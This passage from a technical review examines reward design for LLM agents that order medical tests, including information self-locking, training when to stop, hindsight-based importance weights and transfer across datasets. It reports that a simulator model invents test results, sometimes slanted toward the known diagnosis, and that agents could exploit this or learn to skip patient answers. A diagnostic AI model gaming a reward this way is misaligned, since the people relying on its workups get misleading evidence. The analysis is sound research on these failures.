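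Li and colleagues predicted indiscriminate gathering but didn't test for it. Murphy and Saenz observed premature commitment in all three tasks, though with one small model, invented patients and mostly single runs. The search agent described in the first section, which stopped searching altogether, is another example of gathering too little evidence.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a penalty for asking questions. They separate an agent's skill at choosing actions that bring in information from its skill at updating its beliefs with that information. Training on outcomes can leave both skills weak, which they call information self-locking. If the agent misreads good answers, its good questions don't improve outcomes, so they earn no credit. If it asks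 poor questions, it gets no practice at using good answers.

This could affect Murphy and Saenz's agent. Suppose an answer would improve the decision by 0.10 if the agent used it properly, and the agent does so one time in five. Asking then improves the decision by 0.02 on average, which is less than the 0.03 penalty for asking, so training discourages the question. An agent that used every answer properly would gain 0.10 from the same question and learn to ask it.

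Zou and colleagues define the two skills using b(s*), the probability that a belief b assigns to the true state s*, such as the correct diagnosis:

- The informativeness of the questions is the expected rise in b(s*) from start to finish if an ideal reasoner, following Bayes' rule, processed the answers.
- The belief-tracking ability is the expected sum of all the rises in the agent's own b(s*), ignoring the falls.

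An agent is locked when both numbers are small. Zou and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the training signal for each skill is then too weak to free the agent.

Their experiments include MediQ, in which an agent questions a simulated patient and picks a diagnosis from a list. During outcome-only training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward rose but the number of new facts per question did not. The researchers replaced every answer with "Unknown" to test how much the agent depended on the patient.

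| Agent | Accuracy with real answers | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After outcome-only training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

The trained agent did better with no answers than the untrained agent did with real ones. It had mostly learned to pick a diagnosis from the opening description. It also stuck to its first judgement more often, with a consistency score of 92.8, compared with 78.7 before training.

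To check whether poor belief updates were obscuring the value of good questions, Zou and colleagues kept the questions fixed and let a stronger model or a hand-written rule process the answers. The link between informative questions and reward became much stronger. This result is also relevant to Li and colleagues' comparison of the recall and SIFT rewards, in which GPT-5.1 made the diagnoses. With a strong diagnostician, test results can reflect the value of good evidence, but during training the agent's own diagnosis determined whether it was rewarded for that evidence, at least when η was 0.

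Zou and colleagues propose a remedy, AREW, that is close to a counting reward. It checks whether each question drew out new evidence and moves credit within the trajectory from questions that didn't to questions that did. Because the outcome reward stays the same, the agent has less to gain from asking more. Across nine tasks, AREW raised final performance by up to 60 points. So a signal that treats all new facts alike can help an agent that asks for too little. If outcome-only training does tend to make agents commit too early, any evidence reward, weighted or not, may help partly by keeping the agent asking.

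### Training the decision to stop

Designers can train the stopping decision directly instead of adjusting the penalty for gathering evidence until the agent happens to stop at the right time. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) did this for medical interviews with a 3-billion-parameter model. One model asks the questions, the trained model decides after each answer whether to continue, and a third makes the diagnosis when the interview ends.

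The training examples come in pairs:

1. Take a recorded interview and measure how often the diagnostic model is right after each answer.
2. Find an answer that raises its success rate by at least 50 percentage points. Label the interview up to that point "terminate".
3. Replace that last question and answer with another that leaves the success rate below 30%. Label this version "continue".
4. Have GPT-4o write an explanation for each label, and train the model on both the explanations and the labels.

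The two interviews are equally long and differ in a single exchange, so the model can't get both right from length alone. The untrained model rarely stopped, whatever the interview contained. A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the interview went on, regardless of its content. When a model was trained on the paired examples, its tendency to stop rose sharply at the answers that made a correct diagnosis likely.

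CaRT gave more accurate diagnoses than stopping after a fixed number of questions, when both asked the same number on average. Its advantage was smaller on 200 skin cases unlike those in training, where the untrained model and the ordinary fine-tuned model both did worse than stopping after a fixed number. The explanations helped less clearly than the pairs. On 102 interviews built to test the decision to stop, the model trained without explanations was right 85% of the time and the full version 66%, although the full version made smoother decisions during an interview.

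Liu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on top of CaRT, with a reward of +1 for a correct decision to stop or continue and −1 for a wrong one. This reward did not penalize questions, and the interviews tended to get longer. Murphy and Saenz did penalize questions, and their agents' interviews got shorter. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results fit the idea that the penalty for asking a question helps determine whether interviews get longer or shorter.

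CaRT's labels depend on how much an answer improves the diagnosis, so they don't reward gathering corroboration once the diagnosis is secure. For the Bouveret patient, a model trained on them might stop after the CT, whereas SIFT's reward would favour ordering the endoscopy too. CaRT needs a diagnostic model to score every stage of many interviews, and it doesn't train the choice of questions. A designer could combine CaRT with an importance-weighted reward that trains the choice of tests, but Liu and colleagues leave joint training of questions and stopping to future work.

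Training on outcomes can sometimes teach good stopping without this extra machinery. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, generated thousands of tasks from mathematical problems with known solutions and trained a 35-billion-parameter model on the final score alone. One of their test tasks offers 14 options of unknown value. The agent pays to inspect each one and then claims one of those it has seen. If the best value so far is b, an option with unknown value X is worth inspecting for its own sake only if

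E[max(X − b, 0)] > cost of the inspection

where E is the average over the values X might have. As b rises, fewer inspections are worth their price.

In one published example, the untrained model and the trained model both found an option worth 93.29 early on and eventually claimed it.

| Model | Options inspected | Inspection costs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14 | 134 | −40.71 |
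| Trained | 8 | 27 | 66.29 |

The untrained model kept looking in case it had missed something better, and the extra inspections turned a good choice into a loss. The trained model reasoned that a much better option was unlikely and stopped. In a planning task with eight items, the untrained model made its decision after examining only four, while the trained model examined all eight and reached the best possible score. In these examples, the same kind of reward corrected both searching too long and stopping too early.

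Shen and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, and the averages are less impressive. On tasks with paid inspections, the mean score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376, the smallest gain among the 11 types of task they tested. The model had not trained on that type, and scores are measured against a choice made with hindsight, which no agent could match reliably. Even so, the planning example is hard to reconcile with the view that outcome rewards always lead to too few questions. If Zou and colleagues are right, a larger model that can use what it finds should be less prone to self-locking than the small models in the clinical experiments, because it benefits more from each inspection.

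## What can go wrong with the importance weights?

In SIFT, GPT-5.1 sets the weights with the correct diagnosis in its prompt, but the agent has to choose its tests without knowing the diagnosis, so a sensible test can earn nothing. The weights also cover only the facts in the record, while the simulator sometimes returns results that the record doesn't contain. Li and colleagues don't report checking whether another model or a physician would assign similar weights.

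### A good test that earns nothing

Suppose a man arrives at the emergency department with vomiting and pain in the upper abdomen. Pancreatitis is the likeliest cause, but a heart attack can produce the same symptoms, and the doctor puts the chance of one at 5%. A blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, would settle the question. On a scale from 0 to 100, recognising a heart attack has a utility of 80 and treating it as pancreatitis has a utility of 20. (These numbers are invented, and they treat the test as always right.) The value of the test is

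0.05 × (80 − 20) = 3

The man turns out to have pancreatitis, and his troponin is normal. A normal finding has a weight of 0 by default, so the test adds nothing to criticality recall, and the extra step deducts 0.007 from the reward. If the record has a total weight of 32 and doesn't name a cause for the pancreatitis, an ultrasound that shows gallstones would earn 2/32 − 0.007 = 0.055. The agent therefore earns more for the test that supports the diagnosis than for the one that rules out an emergency.

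The exceptions, such as "no free air" in uncomplicated diverticulitis, are narrow and have low weights. "No gallstones" gets only a 1 if the patient has acalculous cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder without stones, even though the condition is defined partly by their absence. No exception covers findings that rule out a different disease.

Weights set in hindsight can still give roughly the right incentive on average if emergencies are about as common in training as in the clinic. The agent can't tell in advance which patients are having a heart attack, so it has to treat everyone with these symptoms alike. Suppose one in 20 of them is having one. A raised troponin would probably be a hallmark finding in that patient's record. If finding it turns a wrong diagnosis into a correct one that earns 1.3, ordering the test for everyone changes the average reward by 0.05 × 1.3 − 0.007 = +0.058.

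Li and colleagues kept only three diagnoses in the MIMIC-CDM cases (pancreatitis, cholecystitis and diverticulitis), so no training patient has a heart attack as the main diagnosis. The rare-disease set overrepresents uncommon conditions, which make up 202 of its 268 cases, so tests for them are useful far more often than they would be in an ordinary clinic.

GRPO can also distort the average. Suppose each of the 20 patients gets eight workups, identical except that four include the troponin test. In 19 of the groups, the rewards differ only by the step penalty, and GRPO scales this difference up to advantages of −1 for workups with the test and +1 for those without it. In the heart attack group, the rewards differ by about 1.3, but the advantages are still only +1 with the test and −1 without it. The updates therefore discourage the test in 19 groups and encourage it in one. Real workups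 also differ in other evidence, so the step penalty accounts for less of the spread in rewards and the effect is weaker.

### Choosing evidence before and after the results are in

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measured how much easier it is to pick out useful facts once the results are visible. The main experiment used 181 cases that a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, could diagnose from the full record. In the foresight condition, the model requested one finding at a time. In the hindsight condition, it read the whole record, without the diagnosis, and ranked the most useful facts. The model then diagnosed each case in a fresh call, using either what the requests had returned or the top-ranked facts. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

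| Requests made or facts taken | Foresight | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 33.1 | 73.5 |
| 6 | 42.0 | 75.7 |
| 12 | 52.5 | 77.3 |

The hindsight list still led to a correct diagnosis 63.0% of the time when Ling cut it to the number of new facts the model's three requests had produced in each case. That number averaged only 2.09, because some requests repeated an earlier one or asked for something the record didn't contain. Unavailable tests don't explain the gap either. On 120 of the cases, the model was correct 31.7% of the time after three requests, whether it wrote them freely or chose from a menu of findings with the results hidden.

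Some of this evidence supports importance weights. Ling took workups that had led to a wrong diagnosis and added the top-ranked fact missing from each. In the 33 cases that allowed a full comparison, this corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding a control fact from the same case. So a model can identify decisive facts afterwards, even without being given the diagnosis.

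However, as Ling cautions, some of the gap is unavoidable, because nobody can know beforehand which of several sensible tests will show something. Within a single case, a reward based on hindsight can't distinguish a sensible test that came back normal from a pointless one.

### Results that the simulator makes up

For the patient who had swallowed mercury, the simulator's invented blood results differed in meaning as well as size. The only real measurement was 44 micrograms per litre, in urine collected over 24 hours. Over the 16 runs, the responses from the simulator, Claude Sonnet 4, included these:

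| Invented blood level (micrograms per litre) | Interpretation that came with it |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | Normal, no acute toxicity |
| 12 | Mildly raised, consistent with poor absorption |
| 44 | Raised |
| 125 | Markedly raised, confirms acute exposure |
| 185 | Markedly raised, needs immediate intervention |

The 44 is the real urine value with the wrong label, so unlike the other values, it might earn credit if the matching model ignored the label.

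Results that earn nothing directly can still change the reward by changing the diagnosis. In the earlier case of gallstone pancreatitis, two of the three invented CT reports found no gallstones, and the agent got the diagnosis wrong both times. The third described inflammation without excluding gallstones, and the agent got the diagnosis right.

For a two-step workup with a criticality recall of 0.75, that difference would change the reward from 1.24 to −0.01 when η is 0. GRPO would then encourage the CT order in one run and discourage it in another because of what the simulator happened to write.

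Li and colleagues tried a stricter simulator that declined every test missing from the record. They dropped it because the agent received too few results to keep exploring during training.

Fabrication could also help the agent when it shouldn't. The simulator's prompt contains the correct diagnosis, along with instructions not to leak it. If the simulator invents findings that fit the diagnosis, an agent could learn to order tests the patient never had, because the invented results tend to point to the answer.

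### How much does hindsight leak into the cases?

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tested for this kind of leak. They used 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database behind MIMIC-CDM, and sorted the diagnoses into 50 categories. They examined whether hindsight could reach an agent through the diagnosis in the simulator's prompt, the patient history in that prompt, or the opening text the agent reads.

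For the first two routes, they trained classifiers to predict the diagnosis from real laboratory results, then applied them to simulated results. If a simulator leaks the diagnosis, its results should make the diagnosis easier to predict. Across five simulators, adding the diagnosis to the prompt made a difference of at most 1.4 percentage points. The simulated results were also less informative than real ones. Simulators that were prompted general-purpose models, like SIFT's, kept only 16% to 32% of the real diagnostic signal as measured by one classifier, and 43% to 62% as measured by a more flexible one.

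The opening text mattered much more. Four language models tried to diagnose the same 1,053 patients from different descriptions, without ordering any tests.

| Opening text | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Sex, triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary written by a language model in the style of an existing benchmark | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Removing the names of diagnoses lowered all three scores but left the gaps unchanged. Other words still pointed to the answer, such as "melena" (black stools) in patients with gut bleeding. In a replication on 1,091 other patients, with the success criteria fixed beforehand, the two gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points.

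These gaps are upper bounds on the effect of hindsight. MIMIC-IV has no notes from the first conversation between doctor and patient, so some of the extra detail may be what any doctor would have learned by asking.

SIFT's cases probably have some of this problem. The opening presentations for MIMIC-CDM come from the patient history in the record, and those for rare diseases come from case reports whose authors knew the diagnosis. A revealing opening would raise every agent's accuracy and make it easier to earn the fixed part of the reward without testing. It could also inflate the weights, because a fact scores 3 if it and the initial presentation together make the diagnosis highly likely. Comparisons between agents should be less affected. When Zhu and colleagues gave six interactive agents the benchmark-style summaries, all six scored higher but their ranking barely changed.

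The finding about simulators is only partly reassuring for SIFT. The audit covered laboratory results, but many of SIFT's decisive findings come from scans and endoscopies. A simulator describes these in free text, which it could more easily slant towards the diagnosis. The audit also included no proprietary models such as Claude.

An exploratory analysis gives some reason for concern even with laboratory results. Among 175 patients with diseases that blood and urine tests can usually establish, one agent's accuracy was 4 points higher when the simulator had the diagnosis and full history than when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. This may be because the simulator made patients too typical. With the fuller information, it replaced 61% of unexpectedly normal results with the abnormal values the disease usually causes, compared with 39% when it had only the sex and main complaint.

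### Would another model assign the same weights?

Besides hindsight, the weights depend on one model's judgement. De Lima and Yang measured how much such judgements vary, using 142 short arguments from a collection about controversial topics. They paired each argument with all 71 topics in the collection, for a total of 10,082 pairs. For each pair, they measured the probability that a model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the argument offered information worth pursuing on that topic.

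Most correlations between the 11 models' scores were between 0.20 and 0.60. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, agreed least with the others, at 0.09 to 0.22. Models from the same family didn't always agree closely, since the three Qwen models correlated at only 0.28 to 0.37 with one another.

The models agreed more on obvious matches. One argument warned that a multi-party system could make it harder to pass policies. All 11 models gave it a high score for the topic of adopting a multi-party system. But for the topic of opposing collectivism, the largest Llama model gave the same argument 1.00 and all three Qwen models gave it 0.

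At a correlation of 0.5, one model's scores account for only a quarter of the variation in another's. If models disagreed this much about clinical facts, replacing GPT-5.1 with a different scorer could change which workups earn the most reward. The agent would then partly learn the scorer's preferences, which SIFT's reward does not separate from real diagnostic importance.

But debate arguments are a poor stand-in for clinical facts. Whether an argument is worth pursuing has no correct answer, whereas a fistula either helps to establish Bouveret syndrome or doesn't. De Lima and Yang's models were also given no scale with definitions, and none had more than 72 billion parameters. Their scores weren't calibrated against one another and depended on wording. When a later experiment replaced "Yes" with "Valuable", one model's old and new rankings correlated at only 0.46, although the correlation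 was above 0.70 for the nine other models tested.

GPT-5.1 has a much narrower task, since its prompt includes the diagnosis and defines the four scores. Another strong model would probably agree that most routine laboratory values deserve a 0. It is more likely to disagree about supporting findings, where the choice between a 1 and a 2 is less clear. Measuring this disagreement would take only 518 calls to the second model, one for each case in the two datasets, because the scorer rates all the facts in a case at once.

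### Fairer weights

One way to reduce hindsight is to average a fact's score over the diagnoses that were plausible at the start:

average weight = Σ p(d) × w_f(d)

where p(d) is the initial probability of diagnosis d and w_f(d) is the score the fact would get if d were correct. Suppose the Bouveret patient's symptoms suggested a 30% chance of pancreatitis and a 1% chance of Bouveret syndrome. His raised lipase would score 3 for pancreatitis, so its average weight would be 0.9 instead of 0. That gives the agent reasonable credit for checking. But the fistula, if it confirmed only Bouveret syndrome, would drop from 3 to 0.03. Averaging can therefore nearly wipe out the decisive finding in a rare disease. A compromise would be to mix the two scores equally, which gives the fistula about 1.5 and the lipase 0.45.

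Averaging doesn't raise the score of the normal troponin result, which is 0 for both diseases because the result contradicts a heart attack and is irrelevant to pancreatitis. To reward ruling out a disease, the designer has to give credit for the test whatever its result. The credit could be the weight a positive result would have had, multiplied by the chance of the disease, which is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 for the troponin test. In a record with a total weight of 32, a test needs a credit of 0.23 to make up for the step penalty, so the agent would still skip the troponin test. Counting a missed heart attack as five times as serious as an ordinary mistake would raise the credit to 0.75, which is enough.

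Li and colleagues tried neither change, but *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022) used related ideas. Its agent, CASANDE, learned to predict the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that remain plausible, instead of only the true disease. The training reward also prioritized severe diseases, which doctors try to rule out even when other diseases are more likely. CASANDE imitated doctors' reasoning better than existing models and remained competitive on conventional measures. This shows that designers can train agents on such goals, but the paper didn't test averaged importance scores.

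Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CDEG*, replaced the scorer's opinion with an experiment on each fact:

1. Run an agent several times on the same case and pair a failed workup with a similar successful one.
2. Take a fact that only the successful workup found and add it to the failed workup's evidence.
3. Have a separate model choose which of the two workups' diagnoses the evidence supports better.
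4. Keep the fact only if adding it switches the choice to the correct diagnosis, whichever diagnosis comes first in the prompt.

The method also includes a reverse test. If a fact found only in the failed workup switches the choice back to the wrong diagnosis, it is kept as "blocking" evidence, a warning against revising a diagnosis too readily. A normal troponin could pass the main test if a failed workup had settled on a heart attack, but if no workup had made that mistake, the method would give no credit for ruling out a heart attack. A fact can also fail the test because it matters only in combination with another missing fact.

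Dai and colleagues collected such facts from 573 hospital cases and used them to prompt agents to order a missing test or reconsider a result. Averaged over four models, accuracy rose by 7.63% on new hospital cases and 8.88% on cases from a separate benchmark. These results are promising for choosing facts by their effect on the diagnosis. However, they used the facts to guide agents that were already trained, so it is unknown whether the facts would work as a training reward.

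Using several scorers would address the disagreement between models. If k scorers have an average correlation of r with one another, the standard formula for the reliability of their average is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.4, the reliability rises from 0.40 for one scorer to 0.77 for five. Adding scorers only removes errors that they don't share. Five models given the correct diagnosis and the same scoring rules would all give the normal troponin a 0. Withholding the diagnosis would remove part of the hindsight, and Ling's experiment suggests that a model can still rank facts well without it, at least in cases it can solve. None of these studies tested either change as a reward for diagnostic agents.

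Physicians could check the weights directly. Li and colleagues consulted a physician when they designed the grader for MIMIC-CDM diagnoses, and the grader passed all 17 of their test cases. But their appendix has a heading for calibrating the weights with no results under it. Physicians who know the diagnosis may have the same hindsight as GPT-5.1, so some of them should see only the information the agent had and judge whether the test was worth ordering.

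The check would also need a large sample of the facts with weight 0, because there are many of them. If a physician reviewed 100 and agreed with every weight, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an average MIMIC-CDM record would have three or four facts wrongly given weight 0, and only about 16 facts in the record have a positive weight.

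## Do the findings carry over to other diseases, models and domains?

The case for weighting facts by importance comes mostly from one study of abdominal disease. Its findings could carry over to new settings in three ways:

- **Policy transfer:** an agent trained on one group of patients also does well on others, without more training.
- **Recipe transfer:** the same reward improves other models, or agents in other fields, when designers retrain them with it.
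- **Ranking transfer:** weighting facts by importance also beats counting them in other settings.

These can come apart. For example, a weighted reward could improve every agent trained on it while a plain count worked just as well.

### What the SIFT experiments cover

The evidence for transfer is strongest for the training recipe, because SIFT training improved both Qwen3-32B and Kimi-K2.5 on both datasets. Training was also short. With six patients per update, it took about 31 updates on the rare-disease dataset (one pass through 187 training cases) and about 58 on MIMIC-CDM (two passes through 175 training cases).

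The MIMIC-CDM patients were a selected group, though. Li and colleagues left out appendicitis, the fourth disease in the original collection, because language models already diagnose it well. They also dropped patients whose discharge diagnosis was longer than eight words, which removed most of those with more than two diagnoses. Hospital patients often have several problems at once, so excluding them leaves a substantial gap. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested their method on MIMIC-CDM and left broader clinical data to future work.

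Li and colleagues don't report testing whether an agent trained on one of their datasets works on another, such as by running the agent trained on rare diseases on the MIMIC-CDM patients. The rare-disease test set partly makes up for this because they describe each case as a distinct condition, so the agents were mostly tested on diseases that weren't in their training data. But all the cases were digestive or liver diseases from published reports, and the simulator was the same one used in training.

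For ranking transfer there is only the single comparison on rare diseases with Qwen3-32B. How much we can generalise from it depends on how similar the two rewards are in each dataset. Suppose that a workup discovers every fact with the same probability, independently of the others, and that all relevant facts have the same weight. The correlation between the recall reward and the importance-weighted reward is then

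ρ = √(share of facts that are relevant)

In the rare-disease records, 69% of facts have a weight above 0, which gives a correlation of 0.83 between the number of facts an agent collects and the number of relevant ones. In MIMIC-CDM the share is 12% and the correlation is 0.35. These figures are rough because real tests return several facts at once. Li and colleagues compared the rewards on the rare-disease records, where the two are more alike, and counting facts would probably mislead an agent more in MIMIC-CDM. If every fact on the list is relevant, the correlation is 1 and only the grading of relevant facts can make a difference. The search agents trained on short lists of necessary facts are close to that case.

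A bigger difference in the evidence wouldn't guarantee a bigger difference in accuracy. Common abdominal diseases have a standard workup, and an agent that orders a CT and a lipase test for almost everyone may find most of the decisive facts under either reward.

### Why did one agent do so badly on pancreatitis?

The MIMIC-CDM average hides large differences between diseases. The table gives the share of cases each SIFT-trained agent diagnosed correctly, with a strong frontier model for comparison.

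| Disease | Test cases | Qwen3-32B, SIFT | Kimi-K2.5, SIFT | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholecystitis | 27 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.64 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Diverticulitis | 22 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 (GPT-5.1) |
| Pancreatitis | 26 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.66 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Qwen3-32B had the highest score of any model on cholecystitis and the lowest on pancreatitis. The scores correspond to about 20 of 27 patients and 9 of 26 (p = 0.006, exact test). The p-value overstates the evidence a little, because the comparison uses the best and worst of three diseases, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

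We can't tell whether SIFT training made the model worse at pancreatitis, because Li and colleagues compare the trained agents with frontier models by disease but give no such scores for the untrained Qwen3-32B. Overall, the untrained model diagnosed about 36 of the 75 patients correctly, and the trained model's scores in the table add up to 42. That is 0.56, slightly above the published 0.541, so the two figures may come from different runs. If the untrained model also diagnosed 9 pancreatitis patients correctly, training did no harm there and added six correct diagnoses for other diseases. If it diagnosed 15 correctly, training led to six fewer correct diagnoses for pancreatitis and 12 more for other diseases.

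Li and colleagues suggest that weighting can misfire on pancreatitis because no single test is decisive, since the diagnosis takes two of the three criteria (pain, enzymes and imaging). This explanation has several problems:

- A patient who arrives with typical pain already meets one criterion, so a sufficiently raised lipase completes the diagnosis. The scoring instructions give that result a 3, and the preprint's own introduction uses raised lipase as an example of a decisive finding.
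- Cholecystitis requires a local sign of inflammation, a systemic sign and imaging. If scattered evidence were the problem, Qwen3-32B should have struggled there too, but it was the agent's best disease.
- Kimi-K2.5 trained on the same weights and scored 0.63 on pancreatitis.

The grading may be a better explanation. The grader marks "acute pancreatitis" wrong if the record lists gallstone pancreatitis, because those patients usually need their gallbladder removed, but accepts it if alcohol was the cause. An agent that orders a lipase test, recognises pancreatitis and stops would therefore fail the gallstone cases.

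The reward may not correct this habit. With η at 0, an agent that finds the gallstones but leaves them out of its diagnosis gets no credit for finding them, and if it makes that mistake in all eight workups of a patient, GRPO favours the shortest one. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't break down the errors, but reading the 17 or so wrong diagnoses would test it.

The paper attributes the contrast between the two agents to the capacity of their base models. However, the training setups also differed in several ways, any of which could have contributed. Both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, but with rank 32 for Kimi-K2.5 and rank 8 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B also ran in a compressed 4-bit form, had twice the learning rate and could write only 512 tokens per turn, compared with 6,144 for Kimi-K2.5.

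### A trained agent meets patients from elsewhere

The most extensive test of policy transfer comes from a different diagnostic agent. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained DiagAgent on records from MIMIC-IV, which come from one hospital in Boston. They then tested it on 1,507 cases from three other sources: published case reports, transcribed outpatient records and DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patients. Its reward has three terms:

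R = λ₁ × r_diag + λ₂ × r_exam + λ₃ × r_turn

The first term rewards a correct diagnosis, the second rewards relevant examinations and the third rewards using fewer turns.

Qiu and colleagues tested the agent in two ways. In single-turn tests, it read the real results up to some point in a patient's workup, then either chose the next examination or made the diagnosis. In full workups, it chose every examination itself and a simulator supplied the results. The table gives the 14-billion-parameter version's scores and its lead over the strongest competitor the researchers name.

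| Test | MIMIC-IV score | Lead | Score on other sources | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn: next examination is on the reference list | 68.5 | 44.0 | 65.3 | 13.2 |
| Single turn: correct diagnosis | 87.9 | 8.9 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Full workup: correct diagnosis | 62.6 | 11.2 | 63.8 | 3.7 |

DiagAgent's scores held up on the other sources, but its lead shrank in every row. The leads are more informative than the scores, because some sources may have easier cases. Its lead shrank most in choosing examinations. For MIMIC-IV, the reference list is whatever examinations the hospital recorded during that admission, so DiagAgent probably learned some of that hospital's habits along with general medical sense. Those habits would give it little advantage elsewhere.

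The pattern reversed on one measure, the weighted criteria that physicians wrote for a subset of the cases. DiagAgent's lead on these was 7 to 8 points on MIMIC-IV and 11.2 points on the other sources. It averaged about the same number of turns on both, 6.7 and 6.9, so its tendency to investigate at length did carry over.

The full workups are a weaker test than they appear because, although the patients were new, the test results came from the same simulator used to train DiagAgent. Qiu and colleagues built the simulator from MIMIC-IV records, and it has the final diagnosis when it generates a result. The single-turn tests avoid this overlap with training, but they don't show how well the agent recovers from its own poor choices.

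DiagAgent also provides evidence on whether the recipe transfers, and it includes a comparison that the SIFT study lacks. Qiu and colleagues trained three base models, once with the diagnosis reward alone and once with the examination reward added, then ran full workups on the MIMIC-IV test cases. F1 here combines precision and recall for the examinations the agent ordered.

| Base model | Accuracy, diagnosis reward only | Accuracy, both rewards | Examination F1, diagnosis reward only | Examination F1, both rewards |
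|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 61.5 | 32.8 | 43.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52.5 | 53.3 | 34.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3 | 62.7 | 35.4 | 43.7 |

Rewarding the examinations improved the choice of tests in all three models. Accuracy improved less, and two of the three gains were about one point, well within the margins of error of roughly 3.5 points on each score. If the SIFT reward works similarly, much of its accuracy gain could come from the part that rewards a correct diagnosis.

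The Qwen2.5-7B agent trained only on diagnosis also didn't order everything, as Li and colleagues would predict. Its starting model had learned long workups from examples, and training cut them from 8.4 turns to 4.5. None of these agents had a reward that weighted examinations by importance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking transfers.

### Decisive facts learned from one model's mistakes

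Dai and colleagues tested whether knowledge of decisive evidence transfers between models. They used CDEG, which keeps a fact only if adding it changes which diagnosis a model prefers. They collected the facts from workups by two Gemini models and used them to guide four models. The table shows the accuracy gains, in percentage points, on 200 new cases from the same hospital data and on 107 interactive cases made from medical exam questions.

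| Model guided | Its own workups supplied the facts | Gain, hospital cases | Gain, exam cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 6.5 | 11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 3.5 | 11.2 |

All eight comparisons show a gain. On the hospital cases, the Gemini models benefited more, as we might expect if the facts partly reflect those models' particular mistakes. On the exam cases, the other two models gained more, so the benefit does not shrink steadily as the facts are applied further from their source. With 107 cases, a difference of 11.2 percentage points is 12 patients.

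An ablation by Dai and colleagues comes close to comparing weighting with counting. Gemini 3 Flash diagnosed 41.5% of the hospital cases correctly with no guidance, 43.5% with every candidate fact from the paired workups, and 53.0% with only the facts that passed the check for their effect on the diagnosis. Selecting facts this way therefore accounted for 9.5 points of the 11.5-point gain. However, the ablation tested one model on one dataset, and it used the facts to guide an agent through prompts rather than to train it through a reward.

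Dai and colleagues also examined 117 wrong diagnoses by the unguided agent. The agent had missed decisive evidence in 50% of them, had enough evidence in 38%, and had conflicting evidence in 12%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose by 2 points when it was prompted only to gather missing evidence, and by 6 points when it was prompted only to reconsider what it had already found. A reward for gathering evidence may therefore help a model less if its main weakness is interpreting evidence.

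### Questioning lawyers and clients

Outside medicine, the nearest relative of SIFT is an agent that questions lawyers. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning for Legal Inquisitive Conversational Agents*, used transcripts of US Supreme Court hearings to train an agent that plays the part of a justice. The reward for a question depends on the attorney's next answer and is a weighted sum of three scores:

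- Relevance is the highest similarity between the answer and any part of the court's eventual conclusion.
- Novelty is N / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^L]), where N is the number of new words in the answer, L is its length and V is the size of the vocabulary used so far. For short answers, this is roughly the share of words that are new.
- Brevity is −log L, so shorter answers score higher.

Relevance works somewhat like an importance weight. Like SIFT's weights, it relies on hindsight, because it uses a conclusion that nobody knew during the hearing. Novelty is closer to a count, since it credits all new words equally. The two are added, so an answer full of new but irrelevant material still earns something, whereas in SIFT it would earn nothing.

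Lin and colleagues removed each score in turn, and a legal language model rated the resulting questions from 1 to 5.

| Reward | Overall rating | Rating for drawing out new information |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores | 4.34 | 4.47 |
| Without relevance | 4.28 | 4.32 |
| Without novelty | 4.29 | 4.34 |
| Without brevity | 4.31 | 4.39 |

Removing relevance hurt the results about as much as removing novelty, and the order could easily be chance because the differences are small and have no margins of error. The untrained Llama 3 model scored 4.14 overall, so most of the improvement remained whichever score was removed. The ratings also measure how good the questions looked, not whether the answers would help a judge reach a better decision. Lin and colleagues expect to have to redesign the rewards for other legal datasets, which limits how widely the method can be used unchanged.

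Methods that don't train the agent are easier to move between fields. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes a method that builds a network of possible answers and relevant facts from reference documents. The method asks whichever question is expected to reduce uncertainty the most, and stops once it is confident enough. The table compares its success rate on medical and bar exam questions with that of Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that chooses questions on the same basis.

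| Model | Method | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | INFOGATHERER | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | Uncertainty of Thoughts | 32.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | INFOGATHERER | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.8 | 59.5 |

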